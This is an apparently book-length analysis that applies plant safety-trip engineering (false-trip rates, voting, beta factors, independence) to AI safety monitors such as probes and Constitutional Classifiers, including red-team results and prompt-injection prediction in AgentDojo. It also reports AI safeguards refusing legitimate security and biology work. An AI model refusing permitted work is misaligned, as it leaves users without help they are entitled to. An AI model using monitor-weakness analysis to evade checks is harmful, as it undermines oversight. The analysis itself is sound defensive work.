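A migration is easiest to stop before it starts, so the trip should check the whole plan as well as each command. For small changes, many databases offer transactions, which apply either every change or none, so the database undoes an interrupted job. For a larger migration, engineers can write and test a recovery script for each stage in advance. Software outside the agent should run the script, because the trip has just flagged the agent as unsafe to continue.

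Blocking the agent's next command is then not enough to reach the safe state, so the recovery script becomes part of the final element, unlike the vent in the furnace example. If the script fails to unlock the table, the trip has failed too, and the PFD has to include that failure.

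## What false trips cost and how to limit them

A trip that stops an agent halfway through a database migration leaves customers locked out even if the alarm was false, and in that case the trip caused the whole outage. Plant engineers set a maximum rate of false trips when they specify a trip. A language model's trip needs this limit even more, because nearly all the conversations it checks are harmless.

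### Why plants set a limit

A false trip most obviously loses production. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) also lists stress on equipment and hazards while staff restore the system. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains how false trips can also make a plant less safe. Each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake, and operators who no longer trust a trip may bypass it, sometimes permanently, so it won't act when there is a real demand.

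IEC 61511 requires a specification to include a limit on false trips. According to Ye, engineers often ignore this limit, partly because the standards give no formula for the rate of false trips and class the failures that cause them as "safe".

The spurious trip rate is the expected number of false trips in a given time. The lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add up three contributions:

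spurious trip rate = internal failures + false demands + detected dangerous failures that trigger the trip

An internal failure might be a valve that closes by itself. The last term covers equipment that detects a fault in itself and trips as a precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transmitter and a logic solver each cause one false trip per million hours and a valve causes three. Together they cause five per million hours, or about one every 23 years. A plant with 34 such trip systems would have about three false trips every two years.

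False demands come in two kinds. A flame detector may react to reflected sunlight when there is no flame, or it may correctly detect the flame of a welder's torch. A better detector can prevent the first kind, but preventing the second requires knowing what the welder is doing.

Field data on false trips are harder to find than formulas. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives failure rates for individual components, based on field experience. *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) asserts that false trips have become more common as plants have grown more complex, but gives no figures.

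### Nine true trips among 5,600 false ones

Nearly all of a probe's false trips are false demands, so their number grows with traffic. Alfano and colleagues provide the best available estimate of the rate on ordinary work. They ran the Iris probe on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real people's work with coding agents. Iris flagged 18 sessions (0.56%) at the 5% setting and three (0.09%) at the 1% setting.

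The worked example has a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. The table combines these numbers with the share of harmful test traces that Iris detected, 94.1% or 80.2%. Its last row assumes a probe that just meets both limits in the specimen specification.

| Probe | Harmless sessions flagged | False trips a day | True trips a day | False trips per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 5% setting | 0.56% | 5,600 | 9.4 | 595 |
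| Iris, 1% setting | 0.09% | 900 | 8.0 | 112 |
| Specimen limits | 0.05% | 500 | 9.4 | 53 |

If a probe detects 94% of harmful sessions and flags about half a percent of harmless ones, 99.8% of the sessions it stops are harmless, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. At the same detection rate, the probe could flag only about one in 106,000 harmless sessions for half of its trips to be correct.

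The specimen's reset rule would require a human to review each of these trips. At five minutes each, 5,600 trips a day would take 467 hours, the full-time work of 58 people. A reviewer who finds one real case in 600 may also start approving everything, for the same reason that plant operators bypass an unreliable trip.

An average rate also doesn't show which users get the most false trips. Iris flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, ten times its rate on coding sessions. If the requests are independent, someone who sends 20 of them has a 69% chance of at least one false trip, compared with 11% for a programmer with 20 ordinary sessions.

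Of the other detectors, a probe without memory flagged 0.65% of the coding sessions at the 5% setting, and an attention probe flagged 1.62%. Three language models used as text classifiers flagged between 0% and 0.09%, though they judged whole sessions rather than every token. The classifier that flagged none could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.12%, the upper end of the researchers' 95% interval, which would mean 1,200 false trips a day in the worked example.

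Longer sessions give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, and some of these sessions reached about a million tokens. Beyond 128,000 tokens, Iris flagged a smaller share of sessions than the other two probes did. It is uncertain how Iris's flag rate changes with session length, because the group of longest sessions has only 339 sessions, so a single flag changes the group's rate by 0.3 percentage points.

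### How chances to alarm add up

The earlier calculation for a task with ten steps works for any number of independent checks. If each has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance that n checks raise none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this gives:

| Checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

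Real checks are rarely independent. Gao shows that without assuming independence, the chance of a false trip lies between p and np, or between 5% and 50% for ten checks at 5% each. It is 5% if the same tasks set off every check, and 50% if no task sets off more than one.

The Iris results fall between these extremes. In entirely harmless test traces, the probe flagged 0.80% of chunks, and traces averaged about 13 chunks, based on the published counts. If false alarms were independent, they would affect about 10% of these traces, but Iris flagged 5.44%. False alarms probably cluster in certain traces, although variation in trace length also lowers the percentage of traces flagged.

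To limit false alarms to 5% of tasks with ten independent checks each, a designer needs a false alarm rate of 0.5% per check. Measuring the rate on whole tasks is safer because it doesn't assume the checks are independent.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If designers set a threshold using too few harmless cases, it may be too low by chance. Gao applies a standard statistical rule that limits this risk.

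Suppose the designer uses the highest score among n harmless cases as the threshold, and the trip acts only above it. If more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above that threshold, it was unlikely that none of the n did. The probability is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. With 59 cases, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. In general, for a maximum rate α and an accepted chance of error δ,

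n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

The numbers for 95% confidence rise quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05%, the specimen's limit | 5,990 |

By this rule, the 3,217 coding sessions are too few to certify the specimen's limit, even if the detector flags none of them. Larger samples allow lower thresholds. With 100 cases, for example, the designer can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% limit.

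The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They must also come from the same population as the traffic in service. The rule covers only false alarms, so a certified threshold may still miss most harmful cases.

### Gao's four tests

Gao used this rule in four settings. The probes predicted whether a message described a high-stakes situation, whether a model would refuse a request, whether a model would obey an instruction planted in AgentDojo, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

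Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still make an unusable trip. Suppose six of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 94 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.94, yet any threshold that flags at most five harmless cases misses every harmful case.

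The table gives Gao's results for probes that read only activations. "Negative" cases are those in which the predicted event did not happen.

| Setting | Negative cases for the threshold | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detected | False alarms, 10% target | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
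| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

Gao had decided beforehand that a useful alarm should detect at least 80% at both targets, and no probe did. The reasons differ.

For high-stakes messages, part of the problem is the small sample. With 69 cases, the 5% threshold has to be the highest score among them. On average, only 1.4% of negative cases score above that threshold, so it is stricter than the target requires, which reduces detection somewhat. The refusal probe had plenty of cases, so its weak result at the 5% target is mainly due to overlap between the scores of the two groups.

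The AgentDojo probe also had enough cases, but it flagged 14 of 75 negative test cases (18.7%), against a target of 10%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about one in 600. The test cases came from different user tasks, and a new mix of tasks can change the false-alarm rate in the same way when a trip goes into service.

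At the 5% target, this probe detected two of 38 positive cases. Another version, which averaged activations over the whole request, had a much better AUROC of 0.922 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it detected none of the 38. For browser tasks, the sample was too small to set a threshold, even at 10%. A trip without a threshold never acts, so its lack of false alarms is not evidence that it works.

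Activations did help in the first two settings. At the 5% target, combining them with text features raised detection of high-stakes messages from 37.8% to 64.2%, and of refusals from 61.3% to 71.9%. In AgentDojo, adding them to text features brought no improvement. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao also trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target the probe detected more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. At the 5% target, the same approach made detection worse.

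These tests are small. AgentDojo had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao set, and both agent tests used one layer of one small model. Gao does not conclude that probes generally fail. But the results show that a designer can't infer a false-trip rate from AUROC, or assume that a rate measured on one set of tasks will hold for another.

### Legitimate users blocked in 2026

Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, caught some harmless requests, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The company said the safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. At a million sessions a day, that could mean up to 50,000 interruptions, including both false trips and correct ones.

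Specialists set off the safeguards much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable fell back to an older model on about 8% of the tasks in one general test, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one researcher's complaint that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards. In the same article, Suiche, who works at the security start-up Tolmo, defended the safeguards, saying that at launch "it's better to catch more people than not enough" and relax them later.

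Anthropic gives a similar justification for its biology safeguard. It says that starting with a very broad classifier let it release Fable while it worked on a more precise one, instead of delaying the model. On its help page for Fable, the company promises fewer false positives.

Complaints continued after the launch. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how a laboratory method removes human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, which left the expert who wrote the question with nothing to use. Openly available models answered, and the expert rated the best of their answers above the one from Opus 5, though this was one person's judgment on one question.

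techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and a safeguard then stopped the work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that refusals slow down security teams during live attacks, when a delay may help the attacker.

A trip set off by someone repairing their own product is like a flame detector set off by a welder, because it detects real security work but not who authorised it. Plants often switch off flame detectors near welding under a written permit, with someone on watch for fire. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly place fewer restrictions on approved security workers. But techtipsy objects to waiting days for a decision, handing over identity documents and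 giving up exemptions from data retention. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that even verified users may get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal of the same request the next.

Some users respond to false trips by bypassing the trip, as plant operators do. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes security companies that now use several models or run open ones themselves. InternetUA quotes the head of the security company RemoteThreat, who thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models. Confidentiality is another reason to run a model locally, so false trips don't explain all of this shift.

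Such a bypass is harder to notice than one in a plant, where engineers can see that someone has disabled the trip. When frustrated users leave, the developer records fewer false trips, which looks like an improvement.

### Making false trips rarer and cheaper

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce false trips. For Iris, moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting would avoid 4,700 false trips a day but miss about 1.4 more harmful sessions. Requiring a second detector to confirm the alarm can also cut false trips, but it adds another way to miss a demand.

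Designers can also make each false trip less disruptive. A reply from a weaker model is usually less disruptive than no reply, and a quick review is less disruptive than a long one. Telling users what triggered the trip also helps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers check files, web results and stored memories as well as the user's messages. A user may therefore not know that a sentence in an attached file caused the trip.

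Limiting the false-trip rate for each group of users would prevent a low average from masking a high rate among security workers or biologists. Gao describes such a limit but notes that some groups have too few cases to certify one. To certify the specimen's 0.05% limit, a developer would need 5,990 independent harmless cases from every group.

### Who should set the balance

The choice of threshold depends on how much worse a missed demand is than a false trip. At the looser Iris setting, the trip causes about 3,400 additional false trips for each additional harmful session it stops (4,700 ÷ 1.39). If one harmful answer in ten leads to a break-in, as assumed earlier, preventing one break-in takes about 34,000 false trips. At five minutes of lost time each, that is 2,800 hours, which may well be worth it. If only one harmful answer in a thousand leads to a break-in, the lost time is about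 280,000 hours, or 140 years of one person's working time.

These figures combine detection in one set of conversations with false alarms in another, and nobody knows what share of harmful answers lead to damage. But anyone who chooses a threshold makes an assumption about that share, even if they don't write it down.

A plant's owner pays for lost production and for much of the damage in an accident, and regulators protect the neighbours. With a language model, users lose time to false trips, while strangers suffer the break-ins that follow missed demands. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, makes a related objection to Anthropic's decision to give an earlier model to only about fifty companies. It accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but points out that a private firm was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first.

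Government pressure can push the balance too far towards caution. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, at least partly because of a report that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said in Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that this set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. A developer has a strong reason to set the trip threshold low when it can lose its product over one publicised miss but only some customers over thousands of false trips.

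Plant practice suggests setting the tolerable accident rate first. For a widely used model, a public body should have a say in that rate, because the people at risk are not the developer's customers. The developer can then choose the design with the fewest false trips that still meets the target, and publish its false-trip rate for each main group of users. Gao's method instead fixes the false-alarm rate first and then detects as much as possible. This suits a monitor with a limited number of reviewers, but the number of missed demands then depends on how well the probe performs.

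## Combining several trips and counting the failures they share

Moving a detector's threshold only trades missed demands against false trips. Adding a second detector can improve on that trade-off, by an amount that depends on how often the two fail on the same occasion. Plant engineers have formulas for combining sensors and valves, and some field data on how often such parts fail together.

### Three ways to vote

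A tank with two pressure transmitters can be set to trip when either one reads high high, or only when both do. Engineers call these arrangements one-out-of-two (1oo2) and two-out-of-two (2oo2) voting. With three transmitters, they can use two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, where any two high high readings cause a trip. Each part of a trip can have its own arrangement. In one of Ye's examples, three transmitters vote 2oo3, a single logic solver reads them, and either of two valves in the same pipe can stop the flow.

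Either of those valves can also stop the flow by closing when nothing is wrong, so 1oo2 makes the trip more dependable but false trips more common. 2oo2 makes false trips rarer but the trip less dependable. With 2oo3, one dead transmitter can't prevent a trip, and one false signal can't cause one.

The table gives simplified formulas for identical channels that fail independently. As before, λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. In the last column, s is the rate at which one channel gives false signals and r is the time needed to repair that channel.

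| Voting | PFD | False trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ/2 | s |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2s |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 2s²r |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 6s²r |

The 1oo2 formula gives a PFD of (λτ)²/3, which is 4/3 of the (λτ)²/4 you get by multiplying the two channels' PFDs of λτ/2. It is higher because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the interval, when neither has been tested for a long time. At t hours after a test, each has failed with a probability of about λt, so both have failed with a probability of about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. KIVI's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), slides from the Dutch engineers' institute, include this 4/3 explicitly. A 2oo3 group has three pairs that could fail, so its PFD is three times as large.

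A 2oo2 system trips falsely only if one channel gives a false signal and the other gives one before the first is repaired. The first false signal occurs at a rate of 2s, and the probability that the other channel gives one within the next r hours is about sr.

### What a shared cause does to the result

Suppose each channel has one dangerous failure per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶) and the plant tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. One channel then has a PFD of 0.0044. Two independent channels in a 1oo2 arrangement have a PFD of about 0.000026, which is about 170 times lower.

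Real channels are rarely independent. If the same technician sets both transmitters too high, neither will trip at the right pressure. The usual way to allow for this is the beta factor, β, which Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the share of a component's dangerous failures that also disable its redundant partners. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, give the 1oo2 formula with this term included:

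PFD = [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The first term covers separate failures of both channels, and the second treats the shared failures as failures of a single channel. If β is 10%, the terms are 0.000021 and 0.00044, and the PFD is about 0.00046. That is 18 times the PFD for independent channels, and 95% of it comes from shared causes.

The next table adds false trips, assuming each channel gives one false signal per million hours, repairs take 24 hours, and β is also 10% for false signals.

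| Voting | PFD, independent | PFD, β = 10% | Years between false trips, independent | Years between false trips, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 114 | 114 |
| 1oo2 | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | 57 | 57 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 2.4 million | 1,140 |
| 2oo3 | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | 790,000 | 1,140 |

The formulas leave out shared failures where one channel's failure is enough to cause the outcome being calculated, as with the PFD of 2oo2. Including them would lower those results by about 5%.

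Once shared causes dominate, adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps. In this model, adding a third transmitter in a one-out-of-three arrangement would lower the PFD only from 0.00046 to 0.00044. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. The PDS method, which Norwegian oil companies and their suppliers use, multiplies the shared term by a correction for each arrangement. The correction is 0.5 for one-out-of-three, because a shared cause may leave the third channel working. It is 2 for two-out-of-three, because three different pairs could fail together, and this correction raises the PFD in the example to 0.00095.

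### Where the beta factor comes from

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. Humphreys published an early one in 1987, in which they grade a design from a (worst) to e (best) on eight factors, including physical separation, similarity, procedures and training. Each grade is worth a set number of points, and β is the total divided by 50,000. This gives a β of 30% for a design graded a on every factor, 7.3% for all b's, and 0.1% for all e's.

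The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 yes-or-no questions and produces a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements. Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of it: even designers find many of the questions ambiguous, nobody has explained the scores, and fixing one weakness often leaves β unchanged. The checklist also gives a lot of credit for diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment for the same job, but engineers in some industries avoid diversity because technicians may make more mistakes when maintaining many kinds of device.

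Field data suggest that the checklist's range is too low. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at the research institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. With staff from each site, they classified every failure and looked for groups with a common cause.

| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested after the review |
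|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

SINTEF used the study to update β in the 2021 edition of its data handbook, by Ottermo and colleagues. But these values are averages over very different sites. For shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. In the two-channel example, the PFD would be 0.00024 (SIL 3) with a β of 5% and 0.0018 (SIL 2) with a β of 40%. The calculation method matters much less. Brissaud and Oliveira found that all four of their methods gave very similar results from the same inputs.

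Many of the shared failures were unrelated to wear. Eleven shutdown valves failed to close because they were the wrong type, designed to open rather than close. Another 19 closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. On one site, all ten valves on the pipes connecting the platform to the seabed closed at normal pressure but not at the low pressure at which they would have to close in a trip. These faults resemble a blind spot in a probe because every copy has them from the start and a test under ordinary conditions can miss them. The beta factor is therefore a closer analogy to shared misses than λτ/2 is.

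### From broken channels to missed requests

For detectors, the question is how often both miss the same harmful request. Take two detectors with miss rates of 0.06 and 0.10, and ignore outages. If either may trip, a harmful answer gets through only when both miss. For independent misses, the probability is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, it is

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

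The square root is 0.071 here, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.021 and the result is about 0.027. If both detectors must agree before the trip acts, a miss by either lets the answer through, so the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ minus the chance that both miss. The figures in brackets are harmful answers a year, given the 3,650 demands in the worked example.

| Arrangement | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, correlation 0.3 |
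|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 0.06 (219) | 0.06 (219) |
| Either may trip | 0.006 (22) | 0.027 (100) |
| Both must agree | 0.154 (562) | 0.133 (484) |

Independent detectors would easily meet the target of 36.5 harmful answers a year, but detectors with a correlation of 0.3 let through almost three times the target. At that correlation, the second detector misses 46% of the requests that the first one misses, although it misses only 10% of requests overall. Meeting the target would require a correlation of at most about 0.06.

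Some correlation between detectors' misses is likely because some harmful requests are hard for any detector to catch. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard. The first detector misses 42% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, or 6% overall. The second misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the detectors are independent within each group, 2.4% of harmful requests get past both, four times the 0.6% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. The arithmetic is the same as for the two transmitters, with difficulty in place of the time since the last test.

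False trips also depend on the correlation between detectors. Suppose each detector flags 0.05% of a million harmless sessions a day. If either detector can trip alone (1oo2), the pair causes about 1,000 false trips a day. If both must agree, the pair causes about one false trip every four days when false alarms are independent, but 150 a day when their correlation is 0.3. Comparisons of arrangements should therefore hold the total number of false trips fixed. For a 1oo2 pair, this usually means raising both thresholds, which makes each detector miss more.

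A third detector would allow 2oo3 voting. If it also missed 10% of requests and all three were independent, the miss rate would be 0.021, with less than one false trip a day. Correlation would increase both figures, and the service would have to run a third detector on every conversation.

### Why a cascade resembles two-out-of-two

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. If the trip acts only when the second detector confirms the alarm, this is 2oo2 voting, because both must detect the danger. The second detector can remove false alarms but can't catch dangers the first one missed.

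The penalty can be much smaller than the 0.154 in the table. The first detector's alarm only sends the case for another check, so the designer can set that detector's threshold very low. If this cuts its miss rate from 0.06 to 0.01, the cascade misses 0.109 of demands, nearly all of them at the second stage. The second detector then has more cases to check.

Some cascades can flag a request without a second detector confirming it. In the one that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model, which makes the final decision. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, this cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

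### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a working system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that detect harmful exchanges. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. Cunningham and colleagues describe the newest version, which combines one of these classifiers with the linear probe in a two-stage system.

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is answering. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing further happens.
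2. If the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the request.
3. The system combines the two logits into a final score, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The first step works like 2oo2, because a low probe score is enough to let the answer continue. The last step is an average, so a high enough score from one detector can outweigh a low score from the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the final threshold is 0. A probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −2 give 0.75, and the system refuses even though the classifier alone would have allowed the answer. With a probe logit of 1, the total is −0.35 and the answer continues. Averaging can also catch a case that both detectors score as moderately suspicious but that reaches neither one's own threshold.

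The researchers ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 in shadow mode, which scores traffic without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. An earlier cascade escalated about 10%, and its first stage, a small language model, accounted for 77% of its cost because it had to read all the traffic. Replacing that model with a probe leaves 23% of the earlier cascade's cost, and escalating 5.5% instead of 10% reduces that to about 13%, which is consistent with the eightfold saving the paper reports. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

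The flag rate of 0.05% is lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the first generation of the classifiers. Most of this improvement came before the probe was added. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

| System | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team attempts |
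|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last two columns come from paid testers who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counts as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no method that worked on all eight questions.

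The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but the counts of weaknesses are small. If it were as weak as the oldest design, we would expect 198,000 attempts to reveal 3.7 weaknesses, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the single classifier, that chance would be 48%. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between campaigns, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for fewer weaknesses. The results also don't give a miss rate, because testers repeat and adapt their attempts, while ordinary demands come from many unrelated users.

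### Do the probe and the classifier miss different cases?

Anthropic says that the probe appears to detect things the classifier can't, and vice versa. If so, the two would share few misses. The paper's two pieces of evidence both come from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers tried to obtain harmful answers.

The more direct evidence is that combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also did better than combining two language-model classifiers, at the same refusal rate on everyday conversations. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which somewhat overstates how well every pair performs. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the result. But averaging two scores can also help by reducing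 random errors, even when both detectors do poorly on the same cases.

The other evidence is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two detectors agree when each ranks the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agree less than the two language-model classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and classifier make more independent errors. However, this statistic compares scores across all the exchanges, while a safety calculation depends only on the misses.

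Two detectors can have a low rank correlation and still miss the same exchanges. Suppose each scores 100 harmful exchanges and misses the same six, which both detectors score lowest. They rank the other 94 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation is only about 0.17, which looks like near independence, yet the second detector catches nothing that the first one misses.

The Gemini results suggest the same conclusion as Anthropic's, again without a count of shared misses. On long inputs, the selected probe missed half as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a set of attacks rewritten by another model, it missed about twice as many, 42.5% against 20.7%. A 1oo2 pair misses an attack only when both members miss it, so the pair would miss at most 20.7% of the rewritten attacks, and 8.8% if the misses were independent. From the separate miss rates alone, the actual figure could be anywhere from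 zero to 20.7%.

### Counting shared misses

To find out, researchers have to run both detectors on the same harmful cases, at the thresholds they intend to use, and keep the paired results. Here is an invented test with 1,000 cases:

| | Second detector catches | Second detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector catches | 867 | 73 | 940 |
| First detector misses | 33 | 27 | 60 |
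| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The most useful number is the 27 in the "misses" row and column. Independent detectors would share about six misses. The pair's miss rate in a 1oo2 arrangement is 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8% to 3.9%. The second detector misses 27 of the first one's 60 misses, or 45%, which is the nearest equivalent to a beta factor. For the correlation, multiply the two counts on which the detectors agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

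ρ = (867 × 27 − 73 × 33) ÷ √(940 × 60 × 900 × 100) = 0.29

A small test can easily fail to reveal shared misses. If two detectors share no misses in 100 cases, their joint miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Researchers would need 498 cases with no shared misses to show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no more than 0.6%, the figure for independent detectors. Gao used the same rule for false alarms.

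The cases also have to be independent, and the SINTEF study shows how much this can matter. Of the 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, 13 were shared, and these came from only three events, with nine transmitters failing in one event and two in each of the others. Counting every failed transmitter gives a β of 13/54, or 24%. Counting each event as a pair gives 6/47, or 13%. A third method, which assumes a number of transmitters that each event could have affected, gives 18%, and Hauge and colleagues relied mainly on this method when they suggested values. Similarly, if 23 of the 27 shared misses are versions of one request, the test has found one large blind spot and a few small ones, and the 2.7% depends mostly on how many versions the test set contains. It is better to group related cases, report the shared misses for each group, and calculate the confidence interval from the groups.

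A cascade's own records can't replace this test. Anthropic's classifier scores only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, so the rest has no second score to compare with the probe's.

Running both detectors on all traffic would fill that gap, but using the overlap in their catches to estimate how many demands both missed would introduce a subtler error. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. It is accurate here only if the detectors miss demands independently, and it gives too low a number if they tend to miss the same ones. In a year with 3,650 demands and a correlation of 0.3 between the detectors' misses, the first detector catches 3,431, the second catches 3,285, and both catch 3,165. The formula gives 3,431 × 3,285 ÷ 3,165, or about 3,561 demands. Since the two detectors together caught 3,551, this implies that about ten got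 past both, but the true number is 99.

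## Keeping the trip independent of the model it guards

A trip can also share failures with the model it guards. A demand on the trip arises only when the model's training to refuse has failed. If the same fault also defeats the probe, the trip fails when it is needed.

### What the plant standard requires

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires plants to keep the ordinary control system separate from the safety system, unless both are built to the same standard. Under its test for software, functions are adequately independent if neither a failure in a non-safety function nor programming access to that function can cause a dangerous failure of a trip. The current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, according to IEC's catalogue (2026).

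The IEC (2003) guidance on the first edition lists four places where plants normally separate the two systems: the sensors, the final elements, the logic solver and the wiring. Its example of a shared sensor is a level sensor that serves both a tank's controller and its trip. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller opens the inlet valve and the trip does nothing, so one fault both creates the demand and disables the trip.

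With invented numbers, suppose the sensor sticks low once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. Other faults cause 0.1 demands a year, and the trip has a PFD of 0.01. There are no other layers.

- With a shared sensor, the tank overfills 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.021 times a year, or about once in 48 years.
- With separate sensors, a stuck control sensor is just another demand. The tank overfills (0.02 + 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.0012 times a year, or about once in 830 years.

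The guidance accepts a shared sensor only if the sensor's self-checks make such failures rare enough and the trip can still act in time. It says this is difficult in practice even for SIL 1.

Its list of common causes also includes power supplies, software errors and human errors. A shared power supply is a small problem for a valve that closes when power fails, but a serious one for a trip that needs power to act. A technician who misunderstands the process may enter the same wrong limit in both systems.

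The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes how plants have gradually brought their control and safety systems closer together. The oldest arrangement is an air gap, with separate networks, workstations and logic solvers, often from different suppliers. An "interfaced" design adds a simple data link. An "integrated" design puts both systems on one network and may give engineers one workstation for both. In a "common" design, one logic solver runs the control program and the trips, although the modules that connect it to sensors and valves can stay separate.

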